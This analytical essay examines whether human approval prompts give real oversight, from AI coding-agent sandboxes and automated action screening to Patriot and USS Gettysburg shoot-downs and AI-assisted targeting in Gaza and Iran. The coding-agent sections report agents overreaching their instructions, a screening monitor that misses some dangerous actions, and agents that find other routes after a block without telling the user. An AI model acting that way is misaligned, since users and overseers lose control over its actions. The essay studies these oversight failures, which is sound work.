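Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandboxed agent can still alter any project files it has permission to write, and can leak data it has read if the sandbox allows network access. Tight restrictions can also block legitimate work, such as testing a program. When this happens, many products ask whether to rerun the command outside the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind led users to disable the sandbox.

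Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets the agent make changes freely but holds them for the user to accept or discard at the end. It asks in advance only when the agent tries to access sensitive places, because reading a secret can't be undone. On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code needed 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, at almost the same success rate.

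In 11 other tasks, a routine command secretly deleted or overwrote files. When YoloFS showed the agent what had changed, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight of them. In the other three, the changes remained on hold for the user. But a program answered the prompts in these tests, so they do not show whether a person would catch the damage in a final review. The approach also relies on undoing mistakes, and there is no equivalent for a weapon that has already been released.

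### Automated screening

Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a second language model to decide which actions may proceed. According to Anthropic, file reads and other harmless actions skip this check, as do edits inside the project. For the rest, a fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower check then reviews what was flagged. The screening model receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so that they cannot bias it toward approval.

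The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from Anthropic's employees. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%. But the complete system allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond an agent's instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" some work does not authorise an agent to overwrite its history permanently.

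The same screening system blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with 1,053 testers. It blocked 800 that the testers approved, while the testers rejected six that it missed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked only slightly, to 89.6%.

Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, the sample included only flagged sessions, and another language model judged the harm.

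*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 21 products as of April 2026 and reported that risk-adaptive screening "remains academic with zero production adoption". This is not true of later products. In May and June, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) found that OpenAI's Codex offered an optional automatic reviewer. In August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans.

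But not all of these products prompt the user when they detect a risky action. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the user may never hear about it. The system returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. By contrast, hospitals that show drug alerts by severity still present the serious ones to a doctor.

Automated screening also makes it harder for users to know who is deciding. Michael and Roesner compared 21 research proposals with five commercial agents and found that the commercial agents tended either to prompt users often or to make automatic decisions that users could barely inspect or control. When they selected "Needs approval" in Anthropic's Claude chatbot, it still created an email draft without asking. Codex let users turn off its reviewer, but not for individual tools.

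Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and does not recommend it as a replacement for careful review of high-stakes systems. The experiment suggests that few people check this carefully, but a prompt to fire a weapon is meant to be reviewed that way.

### Whether people examine fewer prompts more closely

Screening could help people by increasing the share of dangerous actions among those they review. Suppose 10 of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous. At the error rates above, a screening model would flag about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones. Of the 48 actions a person would then review, one in six would be dangerous, instead of one in a thousand. The other two dangerous actions would run without human review.

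In the one experiment that comes close to testing this, fewer prompts did not lead to more refusals. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task (*overreach*), such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. One group had to approve or refuse each action. Another saw only the ten that a model had flagged, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about each of four kinds of action.

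| Design | Average prompts per person | Overreach prompts approved | All overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Ask about actions a model flagged | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Follow the person's own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so the rules mostly postponed the decision. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, people had approved 133 when prompted. Some may have approved because they were happy with the action. The system asked 31 people about phoning the airport to confirm a flight, and all of them agreed, although the task did not require it.

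The experiment involved only about two minutes of decision time and no real money or data, so it could not show whether fewer prompts preserve attention over months of use. Overreach was common even in the group that saw every action, so the experiment did not test the case where screening should help most, in which a person would otherwise see hundreds of sound proposals for every bad one.

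## Air-defence crews that shot down friendly aircraft

An air-defence crew may have only a minute to decide whether to fire at a radar track that software has classified as a missile, whereas people who supervise coding agents can take as long as they like to consider a command. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army crews operating Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, but both crew members ejected and survived.

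### How a Patriot battery fires

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an army psychologist who worked with the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, describes two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only after an operator authorises it, so the authorisation works as a consent-to-fire prompt. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

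The Army took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where tracks are much easier to misclassify. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for a person to control each step. Hawley writes that the Army became complacent after the war, relied on the automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience.

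In 2003, Patriot crews were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that the United States and its allies deployed about 60 fire units. Over 30 days, these units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

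With so few missiles among so many aircraft, even very accurate software would often be wrong when it reported a missile. Suppose it correctly classified all nine missiles but also misclassified nine of the 41,000 friendly sorties as missiles, or about one in 4,556. Half of its missile reports would then be wrong. A crew could train on software that accurate for a long time without seeing it misclassify a friendly aircraft.

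### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, Tornado ZG710 was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, reports that as the aircraft began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The track did not respond to *identification friend or foe* (IFF), in which a ground station sends a signal and a friendly aircraft replies with a code. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They launched a missile, which killed both airmen aboard the Tornado.

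The symbol was wrong because the classification criteria were too broad. They covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of only those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.

The crew had few ways to check the symbol. The battery could read encrypted IFF replies (Mode 4), but the board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the battery with the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted reply that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have stopped that reply too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a radio link to a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

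The missing reply was also weaker evidence than it seemed. A missile never replies, so a missing reply multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 1/*q*, where *q* is the share of friendly aircraft that fail to reply. If a crew starts at even odds, the odds rise to 100 to 1 when *q* is 1%, but only to 5 to 1 when *q* is 20%, which means one track in six that doesn't reply is friendly. The Defense Science Board gave no failure rate in its public summary, but it wrote that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. Patriot's software had also already used the missing reply to classify the track, so a crew that took it as confirmation of the symbol would have been counting the same evidence twice.

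The launch fits automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's recommendation instead of searching for evidence. According to the British board, the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". But this crew had little other evidence to check. Their best check was to wait, because the system would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. Waiting would have gone against their training and used up more of the minute while a missile seemed to be approaching. The board's summary does not include when in that minute the crew fired, so it is unclear whether they could have waited long enough.

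US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

The published accounts leave some doubt about what the crew had to do to fire. The Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile, which suggests they approved it. Hawley implies that Patriot units were already using the automatic mode, in which case the crew may only have failed to stop the launch.

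### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before any Patriot fired, so they improvised a consent step. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, which kept it from engaging a track until someone returned a launcher to ready.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge of the engagement at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile's own radar seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

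The standby arrangement had merged the usually separate actions of arming and releasing, so an order to arm the launchers also released a missile. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. He had not yet decided to fire, so this was not reflexive approval. A rule requiring a separate action for release would probably have prevented this launch. It would have done much less to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew believed they were under attack.

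The Army's board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, finding that he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, because their display had shown a ballistic missile. Neither he nor the Defense Science Board says how many seconds were available. Lack of time may explain why nobody aborted the missile or recognised the false track, but not why the director gave an order with an effect he did not intend.

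### Habits learned in drills

Habituation to live prompts is a poor explanation for either shoot-down. About 60 fire units made only eleven engagements, nine real and two mistaken, so a typical crew had probably never fired in the war. The standby arrangement was also new when it failed.

Crews had far more practice in drills. Hawley reports that the Army's inquiry criticised training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Instructors judged operators by whether they completed the procedure correctly, and those who did qualified to join a crew. The British board similarly found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been trained mainly to recognise generic threats, not to identify false alarms.

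This kind of practice can make crews fire out of habit when the missile symbol appears. It can also lead them to expect too few false symbols. Suppose a crew has run 100 drills and the missile symbol was correct in all of them. By Laplace's rule, which the section on hospital alarms applied to nurses, they would put the chance of a false symbol at 1/102, or about 1%. In the war, two of the eleven engagements (18%) were mistaken. Crews know that a drill is not a war, but they can't know how often the symbol will be wrong if nobody has shown them a case.

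Hawley's broader explanation is that the Army trusted the system naively and did not prepare crews to supervise it. He considers supervision a different kind of job from controlling each engagement by hand. Long quiet periods made supervision harder. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley had argued against relying on the automatic mode since at least 1992, so the shoot-downs confirmed a view he already held. But he had put the warning in writing eleven years before them, and a member of the Army's investigating team told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened. He also reports that similar errors still occurred in later tests of Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. These test reports are better evidence that training matters than the two accidents,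 but he gives no error rates and does not compare crews trained in different ways.

Drilled operators can also follow the firing procedure correctly when the launch itself is a mistake. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Missile Firing Mishap* describes a missile launch from a ship, apparently during an exercise. One operator heard aircraft preparing to take off and thought the events sounded "real-world". When ordered to engage, another operator pressed the button authorising fire, selected a salvo and assigned a launcher. He announced that he was preparing to fire, waited for a colleague to acknowledge, and pressed the fire button. Two missiles left the ship, astonishing the officers in charge. As in Hawaii's false missile alert, someone mistook an exercise for a real event, and the later steps followed from that mistake.

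### Equipment, rules and training

The Defense Science Board put more weight on equipment and organisation than Hawley did. It listed the poor performance of Mode 4 as the first shortfall, followed by weak links between air-defence systems, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone". It then criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation and the training of crews to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to skies full of friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the same shoot-downs to support a theory that flaws in buying systems and developing software contribute to military accidents. Hawley partly agrees, complaining that the Pentagon tests new systems too late to change their design.

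These explanations are compatible, but they do not apply equally to the two cases.

| Change | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Working IFF on the aircraft | Would have prevented the launch, according to the British board | Probably no effect, because the system was tracking a missile that did not exist |
| Narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Might well have prevented the false classification | No effect, because the system reported a ballistic missile |
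| Full communications with headquarters | Likely to have helped the crew | Little effect, because the order came from headquarters |
| A separate action to release each missile | Little effect, because the crew believed the threat was real | Would probably have prevented the launch |
| Practice in doubting a classification | Might have led the crew to wait | Might have exposed the false track or led someone to abort |

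Training is the only change in the table that might have helped in both cases, but its effect is the hardest to predict. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications and added oversight of firing decisions. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short and that operators moved on before they became proficient.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful that this would work, because people are bad at watching a system for long periods and then intervening correctly at short notice. He thinks an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

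Requiring approval from outside the battery was safer for aircraft but could leave crews unable to stop ballistic missiles. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to obtain that permission, so Hawley judges that the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot units did not fire again in that campaign, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

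### USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, F/A-18 Super Hornets were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The carrier had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, a few hours before, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. USS Gettysburg, which was responsible for the carrier group's air defence, fired two missiles within about a minute, each at a Super Hornet that the ship's crew had mistaken for a cruise missile. One missile destroyed a jet. The other passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

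The Navy published its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". Investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening.

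The cruiser's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks, but TWZ reports that the people on watch did not know it was faulty that night. They therefore had no reason to discount a missing reply. In terms of the earlier calculation, they were treating *q* as small when it was large. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the launches so that a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its radar.

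The case for automation bias is stronger here than for the Tornado, because the crew had more evidence against the classification. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology. They put most of the blame on the commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also found that he had a poor understanding of the situation, which his team could not help him correct.

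Unlike baggage screeners, who almost never see a threat, the crew had faced real missiles earlier that night and may have needed less evidence to call the next track hostile. Such a shift in criterion could happen without any habituation to the firing decision. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, but Gettysburg had been back in the Red Sea for only a few days.

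U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) emphasises insufficient joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that crew members did not firmly challenge a decision that looked wrong. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. But a Navy officer told reporters that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems existed across the surface fleet, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in the ships' combat system.

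Having more people involved did not prevent the launches, even though some had better information. Around the time of the first launch, the strike group's lawyer saw friendly symbols on a track previously identified as a cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that others called for a ceasefire, but Gettysburg's crew ignored or did not hear them. The two launches were only about a minute apart, so a correction had to reach the ship almost at once to protect the second jet.

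The accounts establish that Hodges decided to fire, but they do not describe what was on his display, how long he had to decide, whether a person or the software labelled the jets as cruise missiles, or how many engagements he had already approved that night. Without these details, nobody outside the Navy can tell whether he examined misleading information carefully or approved the shots by reflex.

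Cases in which a crew correctly refused to fire are even harder to find in the record, although they would show whether the approval step ever works. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports that Patriot crews nearly shot down friendly aircraft in 1991. Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire, and Air Force Times does not explain who or what stopped the launch.

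## Approving machine-nominated targets in Gaza and Iran

Patriot units made only eleven engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whereas software that nominates ground targets can send thousands to the people who approve them. Few of those targets are about to attack the reviewer, so the time available to check each one depends less on an incoming threat than on how many targets commanders want and how many people they assign to review them.

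### Twenty seconds a target

Lavender is a system that the Israeli army used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. Abraham (2024) revealed it in *‘Lavender’*, published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call and based on interviews with six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. According to +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Lavender ranked the whole population of Gaza by how likely each person was to be a militant. Using such a ranking requires a cut-off, and a lower one produces more targets and usually more mistakes. The officers said Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war.

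One officer told Abraham that they spent about 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. The check consisted of making sure that the person was male. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) quotes the officer as claiming to have had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Common Dreams quotes a source from the same investigation, identified as B., who also said that verification took "just a few seconds" and recalled that officers had done checks "at first".

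This looks like reflexive approval, but repetition may not have caused it. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the system's reasons or the raw intelligence. B.'s recollection of earlier checks is consistent with habituation or growing trust in the software, but equally consistent with a change in instructions.

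Lack of time is also a weaker explanation than it first appears. If "dozens" means 50, the checks took less than 17 minutes a day in total. The officer may have had other duties, or superiors who wanted targets quickly, but there was no incoming missile that required an answer within 20 seconds. The desire for speed also predated the war. Abraham cites a 2021 book in which the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200, writing under a pseudonym, proposed using a machine to overcome the human bottleneck in both finding and approving targets.

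### What a check of the target's sex could catch

The officers said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases, sometimes marking people with only a loose connection to an armed group or none at all. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* attributes the figure to an internal assessment and says nobody has independently audited it. If it held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, though marking a person did not always lead to an attack. At that rate, if an officer approved 50 names a day, about five would have been wrong.

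Checking that a target was male could catch only a few of these mistakes. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 20 of those 100 are women. Removing the women leaves 80 wrong names among 980, so the error rate falls from 10% to 8.2%. If all 100 were men, the check would catch no mistakes, however carefully the officer did it.

To check targets better, officers would have needed to see the evidence behind each name. Human Rights Watch examined Israeli military publications in September 2024 and found descriptions of methods that could link someone to an armed group through social connections, shared chat groups, or frequent changes of phone or address. It cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* argues that people in a war zone also change phones and addresses because they have fled their homes. An officer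 could tell the two explanations apart only by seeing which pattern had raised the person's score and looking for other evidence.

Even confirming the target's identity, rather than checking only the target's sex, would not have shown an officer who else might die. Abraham reports that the army usually attacked targets at home, at night, with their families present. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when a target had returned home, according to The Conversation. Two of the officers alleged that early in the war the rules permitted attacks expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative.

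### The Israeli military's account

The Israeli military disputes much of this. It told the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972, that it used no AI system to identify militants and that Lavender was simply a database. It did not deny that Lavender existed, Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI*. In a public explanation in June 2024, the military described Lavender as a way to organise and cross-reference intelligence, and stressed that being listed in it did not establish that a person was a lawful target.

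The same explanation covered Habsora, which mainly nominates buildings. The military said analysts had to investigate each suggestion independently and then get approval from an authorised officer. The military's former chief, Aviv Kochavi, had said that Habsora produced 100 targets in a day during fighting in May 2021, compared with about 50 per year previously. Those figures are for nominated targets, and the number of attacks may have risen much less.

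The dispute is partly over what Lavender does. A database that ranks people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group can determine who becomes a target, even if the military calls it a tool for cross-referencing. The dispute is also over how officers used its output, and on this both accounts could be true. The military described its rules, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war, which may have differed from the rules or from later practice.

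The officers' evidence has limits. They spoke anonymously, and the 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own behaviour. An officer who regrets an attack may have reason to emphasise the machine's part in it. But the officers had direct experience of the work, and their accounts agree on how little the check involved. The military has not published records of how long officers took or how many names they refused.

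Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, makes the broader accusation that AI made a mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions, each legally defensible. If so, besides failing to stop mistakes, the approval step created a record that someone had considered each attack.

### From detection to strike order in Maven

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents to piece together how the system works.

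| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Labels possible targets in satellite or drone images and puts a yellow box around them | Reviews and validates the labels |
| Selection | Shows detections on a map with other intelligence | Selects a target |
| Choice of weapon | Proposes and ranks aircraft or other assets that could attack it | Compares time to strike, distance and fuel, and chooses one |
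| Order | Keeps the target, the chosen asset and the order in one interface | Orders the strike |
| Assessment | Shows live images of the result | Monitors the effects |

A person therefore acts at every step, and the strike does not go ahead until someone orders it. But most of these actions move the target towards an attack. A person who compares fuel and distance is deciding how to strike, and may reasonably assume that a colleague has already decided the target should be struck. The demonstrations do not show how a reviewer refuses a target in real operations, or what information about civilians the reviewer sees.

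CSIS describes validating the labels as quick and straightforward, and judges that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". It gives no error rates to support this. Even when the software correctly labels an object as a lorry or a building, the targeting decision may depend on who is using it.

The best argument for Maven is that it leaves people more time to think. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Putting everything on one screen could let them examine each target more closely. Commanders could also use the time saved to attack more targets, and to some extent they evidently have. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran in 2026, ten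 times as many as had been possible before.

That figure cannot show how long anyone spent on a target, because planners had prepared many of the targets before the war and several teams may have reviewed targets at once. A series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 provides somewhat better evidence about workload. A targeting cell of about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, so each person accounted for roughly 100 times as much of the output. But many of the 2,000 were probably collecting and moving data, so the number of people who checked targets may have fallen by much less.

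Language models add another stage of machine judgment. Sources quoted in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) said that Anthropic's Claude, running within Maven, sifted intelligence and flagged possible targets in Iran. A former Maven official told the writer Katrina Manson that such models can find patterns across thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. A reviewer may then receive a written recommendation as well as a picture with a yellow box. The recommendation could draw attention to something the reviewer would have missed, or be so convincing that the reviewer never looks at the underlying evidence.

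### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the opening hours of the war, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Estimates of the dead range from about 120 children to more than 170 people. Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth*. The Times attributed the strike to a targeting mistake during attacks on a neighbouring Iranian base, which had once included the school building.

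The published findings do not show whether AI selected the school, whether a person checked the target, or what any check involved. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, whether the military had used Maven to identify the school and, if so, whether a human had verified the target.

Others have been just as uncertain. In *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran*, the Iranian agency Mehr News quotes a senator who saw "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting in the war at all, but wanted to know for a fact. By then, the head of US Central Command had confirmed that his forces were using AI to sift data, though this does not show that AI was involved in the decision to hit the school. Briseño (2026) reported in *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* that Democratic lawmakers wrote to defense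 officials in September about possibly faulty AI-assisted operations.

Until investigators publish more, Minab is evidence that the US targeting process can approve a very bad target, but not that reflexive approval or AI was the reason. People working entirely by hand can also attack a building because their records are out of date. Some targeting experts think more automation would help with such mistakes, for instance by comparing a target with public maps and flagging any discrepancy for a person to review, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

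### Review times and refusals

No official figures for review times or rejection rates appear to be public for either Lavender or Maven. The only figure for review time is the Israeli officer's estimate of 20 seconds. In November 2026, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn were still proposing questions for legislators to ask the Pentagon about its use of AI in targeting and its protections for civilians (*Questions for Congress*, 2026).

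A published rejection rate would be ambiguous, like the override rates for drug alerts. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, a reviewer who recognises every mistake refuses those 100. A reviewer who refuses one in ten at random also refuses about 100, but stops only about ten of the mistakes and approves the other 90. If the software were known to be wrong one time in ten, a rejection rate close to zero would be more informative, because reviewers would then be approving most of its mistakes.

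Review times are also hard to interpret. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that a clear picture shows a tank, particularly if another analyst has already spent an hour on it. It is far too short to read the intelligence on a person's links to an armed group and consider who else lives in the house. A log would have to record what the reviewer opened as well as how long the window stayed on the screen.

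### What US policy requires of the person who approves

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it last updated in 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Campaigners for a stricter standard, usually called meaningful human control, consider this too weak.

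The phrase is a design requirement, so a console might comply by allowing its operator to exercise judgment, even if the operator approves every target unread and the approval step provides no check. "Appropriate" also sets no minimum for the time or information a reviewer must have. The requirement applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it may not cover software that helps people choose targets for ordinary bombs and missiles, though such software can influence the decision just as much.

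Officials have answered concerns about AI mainly by pointing out that people make the decisions. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring of 2026. Lyngaas reports that the law makes commanders responsible for decisions to kill but places no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the steps leading to a strike. Hegseth's statement could be accurate even if an officer spends only 20 seconds on each name.

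In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted to keep contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use. A system in which a person approves every target is not fully autonomous, so even Anthropic's terms would not have governed how carefully that person checked each one.

Newer doctrine would change the person's role. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved revised targeting principles without announcing them, and Bloomberg reported on them in June. The revision describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The change from initiating to monitoring resembles the difference between Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes. The revision adds that the speed of future wars may require completely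 autonomous systems.

If an operator approves everything by reflex, it would make little difference whether attacks need consent or proceed unless the operator objects. The difference matters when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose software proposes 100 targets that should be refused. The operator examines and refuses 30, approves 50 without looking, and never gets to the other 20. If each attack needs consent, 50 go ahead. If attacks proceed unless the operator objects, the 20 unanswered ones go ahead too, for a total of 70.

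The revised doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and says automation does not replace human thinking. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them, according to The Straits Times. On 25 June the Pentagon announced new AI tools to give commanders options more quickly, and said the tools would not select or strike targets autonomously.

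*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) describes a hearing held on 16 September 2026 by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan group in the US House of Representatives. Witnesses told the commission that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, and one argued that an approval button does not by itself demonstrate control. The evidence from drug alerts and coding agents supports that claim, but it cannot show how often military reviewers approve without looking.

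Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, agrees that current oversight cannot keep up with targeting at machine speed, but wants governments to redesign it rather than abandon it. He notes that in British doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike could be lawful, while a policy adviser considers whether it should happen. A lawful strike might still anger a country whose support is needed for peace. Summers wants allied governments to agree which of these judgments must remain human before they fully integrate the software. Reviewers would then have a definite question to answer, which the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not give them.

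The Pentagon has already had an opportunity to write such a rule. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum ordering it to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. No updated directive appeared to have been published by early December, so the 2023 wording was still the public standard. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon was meanwhile setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together, aiming to begin initial operations by October 2027.

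## What the cases share, and what they predict for weapon consoles

Neither Israel nor the United States has published records showing how carefully its reviewers examine nominated targets, so predictions about those reviewers have to draw on other settings and a few experiments with military personnel. In the table below, "yes" means letting something go ahead, whether by approving a request, overriding an alert, clearing a bag or leaving an alarm unanswered.

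| Case | How often the prompt appears | How often "yes" is right | Time to decide | Cost of "no" | Feedback after a wrong "yes" | Best-supported mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App permissions, three-week test | About 5 a weekday | 63% | No limit | Finding another app | None | Habituation |
| Chrome's old connection warning | Once a month or less for most users | Usually | No limit | Losing the page | Rare | Cry-wolf effect |
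| Hospital monitor alarms | One every four minutes per nurse | 87% to 99% | Minutes or less | Leaving another patient | If the patient visibly worsens | Cry-wolf effect or workload |
| Drug-order alerts | About 800 a year per clinician | About 91% in one study | Set by the doctor | Changing the order, sometimes delaying treatment | Rare and late | Unsettled: distrust, overload or habit |
| Therac-25 pauses | Up to about 40 on some days | Usually | No limit | Interrupting treatment | Often late | Misleading display, perhaps with habituation |
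| Train warning horn | Many times a shift | Always, for the button press | 2 to 3 seconds | An unwanted stop | None from the button | Automatised action sequence |
| Hawaii's missile alert | 26 drills across several shifts | Always, in drills | About five minutes | No warning of a real attack | Within minutes | None of the six: a false belief |
| Baggage screening | Every bag | Almost always | Limited by the queue | A bag search | Only for artificial threats | Low-prevalence effect |
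| AI coding agents | Dozens a task | Nearly always | No limit | Slower work | Quick for lost files, uncertain for leaks | Habituation, with uninformative prompts |
| Patriot, 2003 | 11 engagements by about 60 units | 9 of 11 | About a minute | Possibly being hit | Quick and severe | Automation bias for the Tornado, an unintended launch for the F/A-18 |
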